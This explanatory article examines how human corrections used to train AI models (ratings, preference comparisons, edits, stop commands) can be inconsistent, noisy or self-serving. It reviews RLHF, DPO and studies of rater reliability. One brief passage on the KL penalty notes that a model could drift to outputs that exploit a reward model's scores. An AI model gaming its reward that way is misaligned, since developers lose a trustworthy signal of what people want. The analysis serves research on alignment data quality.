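# When human corrections to AI models are inconsistent, noisy or self-serving

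## What do learning systems assume about the person who corrects them?

Broadly, a correction is any human act meant to change what an AI model does, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, an edit, an instruction, an objection or a command to stop. Developers collect corrections in bulk from paid raters and ordinary users, and train language models on them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most such methods treat a correction as evidence that the person has a stable intent. But people contradict themselves, change their minds, answer questions on which they have no opinion, and sometimes correct a model because the change would benefit them.

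Suppose a manager has an AI assistant write a weekly project summary. In the first week she says the summary is too long and asks for three sentences. In the second week she gets three sentences and adds a paragraph on missed deadlines. In the third week the assistant offers two versions of equal length, and she picks the one that leaves out the missed deadlines, including one her own team missed that week. No simple rule for summaries fits all three corrections. She may have changed her mind, clicked in a hurry, or wanted to keep her boss from reading about the delay. A system that learns from her corrections has to interpret them somehow, and its designers build most of that interpretation into the training formula before she has corrected anything.

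### Where corrections go

Some of the manager's corrections may change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour for every user. Others may go into a memory that the system loads in later sessions with the same person, and the rest last only for the current task.

AI companies tend to train their models on user ratings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for business customers, whose chats the company does not train on by default.

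Developers collect preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two outputs is better, mainly for training and evaluation. The interface limits what the person can express. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an early interface for Anthropic's Claude models that used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let people choose a tie. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to chosen or rejected, so slight and strong preferences get the same label in training.

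A user's edits to a model's output can also be used to train the model. Under a policy that took effect on April 24, 2026, GitHub may train on the suggestions that people accept or modify in the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster training loop for Composer, a model in the Cursor coding tool. The team turns users' responses into reward signals and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. They also track whether the model's edits remain in the user's code. But a user may delete a function because the project changed direction, and in the log this may look the same as deleting it because the model wrote it badly.

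A correction given in conversation first affects the current task, because it becomes part of the text the model works from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also save notes on a user's corrections, and it loads an index of those notes at the start of later sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. If two standing instructions contradict each other, the agent may pick one arbitrarily. A correction that isn't saved to a file can be lost even within a long session, when the software condenses the conversation to save space.

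A stop command has the most limited effect. Pressing Escape in Claude Code halts the agent mid-action and keeps the conversation, so the user can redirect it. Anthropic's guide to the tool also advises anyone who has corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue to clear the session and write a better prompt, because the failed attempts clutter the context. If the agent misreads a correction made during a session, the mistake affects one task. The same misreading recurs for one user or project if it is saved to memory, and it can affect everyone who uses the model if it is trained into the weights.

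### RLHF and DPO, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a version of RLHF that later work often takes as the standard. They hired 40 contractors as raters and proceeded in three steps:

1. Raters wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
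2. Raters ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights towards higher scores.

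In the third step, the reward model takes the place of the raters. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

Getting from choices to scores takes a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still describe as the predominant approach:

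P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B, rA and rB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the output the rater chose, y⁻ is the output she rejected, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

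The reinforcement-learning step then maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce outputs on which the reward model's scores mean little.

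Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the model that best solves the penalised objective gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the score gives

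r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the optimal model and Z(x) is a normalising sum that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

L = −E log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

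L is the quantity that training minimises, and E is the average over all comparisons in the data. π(y|x) is now the probability that the model in training gives output y for prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen starting model. The other symbols mean the same as before. Each update makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, and the effect is strongest where the model's implied scores disagree most with the label. DPO removes a stage of training but still assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

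### What the Bradley–Terry model allows and what it rules out

The model already allows for inconsistency. Suppose A scores one point above B, which the formula converts to a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. If she answers twice, independently, she gives the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, so someone who reverses herself on the other 39% of such repeats can still fit the model perfectly.

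| Score gap between A and B | Chance of preferring A | Chance that two independent answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity first among the model's assumptions, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. This is true of the scores, but single answers can still form a circle. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, three independent answers do so about 13% of the time. The model does rule out a rater who usually prefers A to B, usually B to C, and usually C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such circles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as when the manager judges one pair of summaries on length and the next on tone.

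The formula also cannot represent error that depends on order, time, rater or motive, because its right-hand side contains only the two scores. Suppose A's true score is one point higher than B's, and the manager favours whichever version she reads first by the equivalent of one point. If A always comes first, she will pick it 88% of the time, and training will infer a gap of two points, a mistake that no one could detect from the labels alone.

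Differences between raters disappear in a similar way. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) separates the probability that one rater picks an answer from the average over all raters, and a figure of 73% could describe either. If every rater picks A 73% of the time, retest agreement (the same rater judging the same item later) and agreement between different raters are both 61%. If 73% of raters always pick A and the others always pick B, retest agreement is 100%, while agreement between raters is still 61%. A dataset with one label per pair looks the same in both cases.

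Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still moves towards the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. They also show that data can fit the model for reasons that have little to do with anyone's underlying scale of preference. If a developer draws the winning answers from one source and the losing answers independently from another, the model can always represent the result. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a latent preference existed.

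*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same reasoning to demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical pushes and switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice from a set of options, where the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula plus a coefficient for how reliably the person chooses well. For the off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it implies that the person would rather the robot stand still from that point on than do whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues argue that the robot should learn from this and avoid the same disaster in future. They acknowledge that the designer may guess the implicit options wrongly, because nobody observes them. A user who presses Escape because a visitor has arrived was not comparing two courses of action.

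### Five assumptions

Taking a correction at face value, as evidence of what someone wants, requires roughly this:

1. The person has a preference.
2. The preference is stable.
3. The question captures it.
4. The person reports it sincerely.
5. Errors are independent of one another.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find that standard RLHF relies on a similar chain of assumptions: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the truth when people disagree. They accept that these assumptions plausibly hold for many tasks, especially where one answer is clearly better, and worry most about value-laden or unfamiliar questions. Lambert goes further and holds that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions usually used to justify reducing preferences to one number. Those conditions come from a 1947 theorem by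 von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant alternatives in a gamble. Lambert's claim seems too strong for a choice between working and broken code, but about right for a choice between two poems.

The third assumption can fail without any visible inconsistency. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers every time, so asking again would not reveal that they are answering different questions.

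Large datasets are reassuring only if their labels are independent. With 100 independent labels on a pair that raters split 73 to 27, the standard error of the estimate is about four percentage points, and more labels reduce it further. If all the raters lean towards the first answer, more labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias. Neither the chain that Ghafouri and colleagues describe nor the list in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes sincerity, but the training formula depends on it just as much, because a false report enters the data exactly as a true one does.

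### Kinds of unreliability

"Noise" is too loose a word for the ways in which these assumptions fail. The manager can illustrate six of them.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A slip with no pattern behind it | She means to click A and hits B. |
| Order effect | A change in a judgement caused by what the rater saw or answered before it | After three rambling summaries, an average one strikes her as crisp. |
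| Drift | A lasting change over time in a person's standard or preference | A month of short summaries leaves her wanting detail, and she goes on wanting it. |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed while answering, from whatever the question makes salient | She has never thought about tone until two versions differ in it, and decides she likes the formal one. |
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question | A form demands a score for the greeting "Good morning", so she enters 7. |
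| Self-interest | A correction that serves the person who gives it at the expense of the task | She picks the version that omits her team's missed deadline. |

Researchers often describe random error with a flip rate, ε, which is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the intended one. Unlike the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, the flip rate doesn't shrink as the gap between two answers' scores grows, because a slip of the finger is as likely on an easy question as on a hard one. At a gap of five points, the model gives the worse answer less than a 1% chance of winning, and a flip rate of 10% raises that to about 11%.

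Order effects and drift can produce the same pair of contradictory answers, but a learning system should treat them differently. The manager's latest answer is the best guide to what she wants now if her standard has drifted, but it deserves no special weight if she was reacting to the summaries she had just read.

Constructed preferences and non-attitudes are harder to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Someone with a non-attitude has no preference to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, random answers from a rater with no opinion look the same as answers from a rater who has thought hard and finds the two outputs equally good.

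Unlike inconsistent or noisy corrections, a self-serving correction can satisfy all five assumptions. The manager sincerely prefers the summary without the deadline and would choose it again next week. A system that learned her preference correctly would still write bad summaries for her boss. Strategic misreporting is a narrower case that does break the sincerity assumption. A rater misstates her views to move the trained model in her favour, for instance by marking every long summary as terrible when she finds them only slightly too long.

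## How often do people contradict their own judgements?

When researchers ask people to judge the same thing twice, about a quarter of the answers change. Many of these experiments used items that people were likely to waver on, so the figure can't be taken as the rate for corrections in general. Developers seldom know the rate in their own data because they rarely ask a rater about the same item twice.

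### Asking the same person again

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had raters label the same items twice, two weeks apart, in four language tasks. Two tasks concerned social meaning. Raters judged whether a text is offensive and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two were more linguistic, and raters judged whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). For each task, the researchers chose 50 items that earlier raters had disagreed on. Thirty people started, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

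| Task | Agreement between raters | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Sentiment and entailment had three possible labels and the other tasks had two, which explains part of the difference between tasks, because more labels give people more ways to contradict themselves. The true consistency rate could be higher than 74.2%, since people would presumably answer less contested items more consistently, or lower, since the 14 people who dropped out may have been less consistent than the 16 who stayed.

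Overall, two different raters disagreed on 33.3% of items, and a single rater disagreed with herself on 25.8%. So roughly three quarters of what looks like a difference of opinion between people is no more than one person's inconsistency would produce.

Very few researchers in computational linguistics check whether raters contradict themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the field's main archive, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that report retest agreement, or under 0.07%. Many of the others had no labels to retest, so the share among relevant papers must be higher. Of the 56, most of those that give the interval between ratings repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answers, so the reported agreement may overstate their consistency. Two of the 56 varied the interval, and both found more inconsistency after longer gaps.

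An earlier experiment on hate speech had almost the same result. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Retest agreement was 74.5%. The researchers expected people to be less consistent when a text came back in the other language, but agreement was slightly higher (76.9%, against 72.3% when the language stayed the same).

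Individuals in the hate-speech experiment repeated between 20% and 91.6% of their yes/no answers. Random answers would match 50% of the time, so the person who scored 20% may have mixed up the two labels in one of the rounds, since the researchers shuffled the order of the response options. The majority label was more consistent than the average person, staying the same for 88.4% of items.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

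With so few people, that difference could be due to chance (it is about 1.4 standard errors), but it is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The raters could also answer "about the same", so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have switched from a preference to a tie. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their modelling experiments, which a developer can't do after reducing every answer to chosen or rejected.

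Survey researchers have studied the problem for much longer. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two profiles, such as two candidates described by several attributes, which is fairly similar to choosing between two AI outputs. Only moments passed before the question was repeated, so few people can have had a new reason to change their minds.

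### What a 75% figure can hide

Suppose raters give yes/no labels and retest agreement is 75%. This could mean that raters know what they think about every item and sometimes record the opposite. With a flip rate of ε, two answers match when both are right or both are flipped:

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.75, which gives ε ≈ 0.146

A 14.6% flip rate on every item would produce the observed figure of 75%. Raters who are perfectly consistent on half the items and answer the rest by coin toss would also produce it, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

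A developer's best response depends on which of these is true. Suppose she collects five independent votes per item and takes the majority. If every vote has a 14.6% chance of being flipped, the majority is wrong only about 2.5% of the time, because at least three of the five votes must be flipped. If raters are instead tossing coins on half of the items, the majority of five votes on those items is as random as a single vote. The extra votes may even do some harm there, because she could mistake a 4–1 majority for evidence.

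Asking twice can't separate the two cases, but asking five times can:

| Split among five answers | 14.6% flip rate on every item | Coin-flipping on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 45% | 53% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 16% |
| 3–2 | 16% | 31% |

The four-task experiment seems to fall between these extremes. If every item had the same chance of a repeated answer, retest agreement would still vary by chance from item to item, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 16 raters. If half the items were certain and half were coin tosses, the standard deviation would be about 27 points. Abercrombie and colleagues observed 16.3. Some items are harder to judge consistently than others, but they don't divide neatly into items that raters always answer the same way and items they answer at random.

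Raters in that experiment differed much less in consistency than items did. Their individual scores ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with about 3 from chance alone. Removing the least consistent raters would have achieved little. The much wider range in the hate-speech experiment suggests that this won't hold for every group of raters.

Abercrombie and colleagues also investigated why some items received inconsistent labels. They reasoned that raters should disagree with each other on subjective items but stay consistent with themselves, because people hold different but settled views. Ambiguous items should produce low agreement both between raters and within them. To test this, two researchers with postdoctoral training labelled every item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward.

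The two experts' labels didn't predict the agreement scores. The theory may be wrong, but the test was weak because the experts often disagreed on the labels. Their Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for entailment and 0.02 for anaphora. For now, a developer who sees low agreement of both kinds can conclude that a label is unreliable, but can't tell whether better instructions would fix it.

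### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The two ways of reaching 75% correspond to an old dispute in political science. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question at intervals. He concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" (quoted in Zaller and Feldman, 1992), even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. Researchers came to call such answers non-attitudes.

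Converse's model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. This implied that anyone who changed their answer between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their later answers should be unrelated to their earlier ones. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in power and housing, and came fairly close on others.

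Critics blamed the inconsistency on poor questions rather than a lack of real opinions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated that vague questions and response categories caused nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. On this view, each person has a stable attitude, and averaging several of their answers should recover it.

Jenke and King reject both accounts as the main explanation. They rewrote four questions from a major American election survey to remove known faults, such as missing labels and two questions combined into one. Instability rose slightly for two of the questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human judgement, which would persist even if people had real preferences and the questions were well written.

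If Converse's critics are right, averaging a person's repeated answers should help more than his model implies, because most people have some leaning for the average to recover. But part of the critics' case is that people do have preferences on major public issues. It is much less obvious that people have preferences about a chatbot's greeting, or between two nearly identical summaries.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 for another possibility, that people don't have a complete ranking of options in their heads and that they construct many of their preferences when asked. Part of the evidence is preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in experiments where people chose A over B and then gave B the higher number. A rater who did this would teach a reward model different things depending on whether the developer asked her to compare answers or score them.

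Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to RLHF and proposed treating four kinds of answer differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences. They would address measurement artefacts, such as a high score from someone who misunderstood the task, with a better interface or better screening. Only genuine preferences, which may still be rather unsettled, would be given full weight in training. The difficulty is telling from an answer which kind it is.

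### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, neither designed to test for it. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers with a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

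To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues turned the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

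Both figures include pairs that a careful rater might well score differently. In PRISM, 136 pairs crossed the threshold, but the prompt and the answer were both identical in only 65 of them. The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that the two prompts in four of these pairs differed in how harmful they were. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school holds. Raters scored the second about 23 points higher on average, which seems sensible.

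The three PluriHarms pairs judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. The choice of pairs also affects the result in PRISM, where using a much larger pool of candidate pairs raises the inconsistent share from 19.9% to about 55%.

Some individual contradictions are hard to defend under any interpretation. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. In PluriHarms, one person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

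The reactor wording affected more than one unusual rater. Among everyone who scored both prompts, the first averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. People may have reacted to the word "override", as we would expect if they constructed their preferences while answering. They may also have thought that a plan to maximise power was a slightly less harmful request, since a single researcher had decided that the two prompts were equivalent.

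Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given very different scores to the same answer from the same model. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because they found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Because all 44 cases had already failed the consistency test, the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among the more than 68,000 scored answers in PRISM.

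The 44 cases may not all be retests, either. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the interface showed two answers from the same model, which could be identical. One of the cases is a reply to "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which a person is unlikely to have typed in two separate conversations. The rater scored the two copies 91 and 50, and probably saw them side by side. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, so some raters may not have moved one of the sliders. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on a scale is more demanding than ranking and adds noise to each person's answers.

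### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

The filter doesn't use repeated items, because PluriHarms has none. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores:

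inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores within a theme vary as much as her scores overall. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also come from good judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 10 to an innocent question about privacy and 90 to a request for a stranger's home address will have high variance within the theme without contradicting herself.

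Raters below the median ratio also scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average, and a rater's ratio correlated with her mean harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. But raters near the top of the scale may look consistent merely because their scores have less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores that average m can have a variance of at most m(100 − m), which is 2,500 for an average of 50 and 900 for an average of 90.

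Dividing by each rater's own variance partly corrects for the ceiling, but not for scores that bunch within particular themes. Someone who gives 100 to everything that mentions children, and varied scores elsewhere, gets a ratio of zero for that theme, so she would count as perfectly consistent without having judged the same prompt twice. The ceiling therefore probably explains some of the correlation, though how much is unknown. Repeating identical prompts, and comparing raters who started from similar scores, would help to find out.

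The headline figure of 18.6% may combine two comparisons. In their detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of low-inconsistency raters reversed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Panels of high-inconsistency raters reversed it on 11 prompts, which may overlap with the 17. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts.

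Some of those labels would have flipped even if all raters were equally consistent, because the filter selects stricter raters and many prompts are rated near the middle of the scale. A developer might think the filter was removing noise when it was mostly imposing a stricter safety policy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered data would train a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting raters with particular traits.

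### Were the raters just not paying attention?

Paid raters work quickly, and some of their contradictions must be slips. Abercrombie and colleagues concede that inattention may explain part of their result. If inattention explained most of the result, developers could keep the standard assumption that preferences are stable and hire more careful raters.

The hate-speech experiment provides some evidence against this. The 74.5% figure comes only from the 22 people who passed every attention check, and Abercrombie and colleagues got comparable agreement when they included the six who hadn't. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about PluriHarms. Its raters had passed attention checks and could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones, yet some gave very different scores to equivalent requests.

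Attention checks catch people who aren't reading at all, though, and are less likely to catch someone who drifts off for ten seconds. A lapse that brief could produce a swing from 100 to 0 on a single pair. Two of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms were about technical subjects, and 22% and 24% of raters gave the prompts in these pairs scores more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so on the third pair, which asked harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Lapses should be about equally common on easy and hard prompts, so they probably explain about a fifth of the large swings on the technical pairs.

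Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that the PRISM contradictions vary with the type of content. All 18 cases involving generic small talk were non-attitudes, and none of the value-laden cases were. This reply is weaker because the researchers considered the type of content when deciding what counted as a non-attitude.

### Choices that people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if someone swapped their choice for the opposite one. Psychologists call a failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

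Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other, muddled answer for its "specific and accurate information".

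The experiment doesn't establish that the original choices were arbitrary, because preferring a text and later recognising it are different abilities. The manager in the earlier example might always pick the shorter of two summaries, for a good reason, and still forget within a minute which of two unfamiliar paragraphs she had clicked on. Wu's page made recognising the chosen answer harder by showing only one answer, with no A or B label to check against.

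The reasons people gave suggest that many of them retained something of their first choice. Language models sorted the justifications by which answer they matched, and Wu checked the results. In 34.5% of swaps, the justification fitted the answer the person first picked, compared with 21% where it fitted the substituted text. In another 35.5%, it was too generic to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants noticed the manipulation but didn't object to any swap, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

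Showing people the same pair again later, to see whether they choose the same way, would be a better test of whether a choice was arbitrary. Wu leaves this to future work and instead examines how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the answers and the platform records the click before asking for an explanation, so choice blindness doesn't by itself corrupt a label. It is more of a problem for developers who use written reasons to check whether a preference is real, because people's justifications for choices they had never made were as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

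## How do order, fatigue and interface change feedback?

The order of the items, the length of the job and the layout of the form can push most raters in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't correct that bias. Most of the measured effects are only a few percentage points. The big exception is showing raters a model's suggestion before they answer.

### What each effect leaves in the data

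| Effect | What happens | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A bad answer makes the next one look better. | Scores move away from the previous score. |
| Assimilation | The rater focuses on what neighbouring items share. | Scores move towards the previous score. |
| Anchoring | The rater starts from an earlier score or a suggestion and adjusts too little. | Scores stay close to the anchor. |
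| Gambler's fallacy | After several yeses, the rater feels that a no is due. | Labels alternate too often. |
| Fatigue | The rater takes less care as the job goes on. | Agreement falls, the same label repeats for longer, or label rates change with position. |

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the first four patterns in existing datasets by fitting this equation:

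label = β₀ + β₁ × (previous label) + β₂ × (expert label) + error

The expert label stands in for the rating the item deserves, so β₁ should be zero if raters judge each item on its own. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation or anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The equation can't separate the two explanations in either case.

In two tasks with two possible labels, β₁ was negative, meaning raters were less likely to choose a label they had just used. When raters scored machine translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was positive but small, meaning scores leaned slightly toward the previous one. Among the reliable raters, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, so practice seems to have reduced the bias.

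Averaging over raters didn't remove the order effect. Translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one, and the gap was still 0.12 when Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 raters who had all seen the translations in the same order. A β₁ of 0.03, the average for reliable raters, would produce a gap of only about 0.07, so some of the translations that followed poor ones may simply have been worse.

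Raters sometimes notice these effects themselves. One rater interviewed for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) suspected that several subjective texts in a row had made the next ones seem more objective, which would be a contrast effect.

Context can also make ratings more accurate. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had people rate the emotion in clips from recorded monologues. Some heard a speaker's clips in their original order, and others heard clips from all speakers shuffled together. Ratings in the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports of how they felt, but the raters agreed with each other slightly less, so a developer who picked the method with higher agreement would have got less accurate ratings.

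### Fifty tweets in a row

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels that 908 people gave to 3,000 tweets, in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a hate speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an offensive language label.

Fatigue could explain the decline if tired raters fall back on "no". Raters could also have got used to offensive tweets and raised their threshold, or learned to apply the definitions more strictly. To separate these explanations, researchers would need labels for the same tweet both early and late in a batch, and after different tweets. They had neither, because the tweets in each batch were put in one random order that was the same for all 15 raters.

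The fixed order also makes it less certain that order had any effect. Only 60 tweets appeared in each position, so milder tweets could have landed late in the batches by chance. The published standard errors are about the size expected from 44,550 independent labels, but the 15 labels on each tweet aren't independent, because they all depend on the same text. If two people's labels for a tweet have a correlation of about 0.3 for hate speech and 0.4 for offensive language, which seems plausible given the agreement rates in this dataset, the declines are roughly 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors from zero, rather than 3.8 and 5.6. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have caused the trend.

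### Fatigue over weeks

Longer jobs could produce larger effects. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about two months. Agreement between them fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers read as a sign that the students were labelling automatically.

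The evidence for fatigue is weaker than it looks. Given how common each label is in the finished dataset, a random order would produce runs of the same label with an average length of about 1.6, so the late runs are only slightly longer than expected by chance. The students also worked faster over time, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped.

Timing predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines spread the later work over more days. But 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but those who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together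 and talking. If so, the early agreement was too high, and the later decline is weaker evidence of fatigue.

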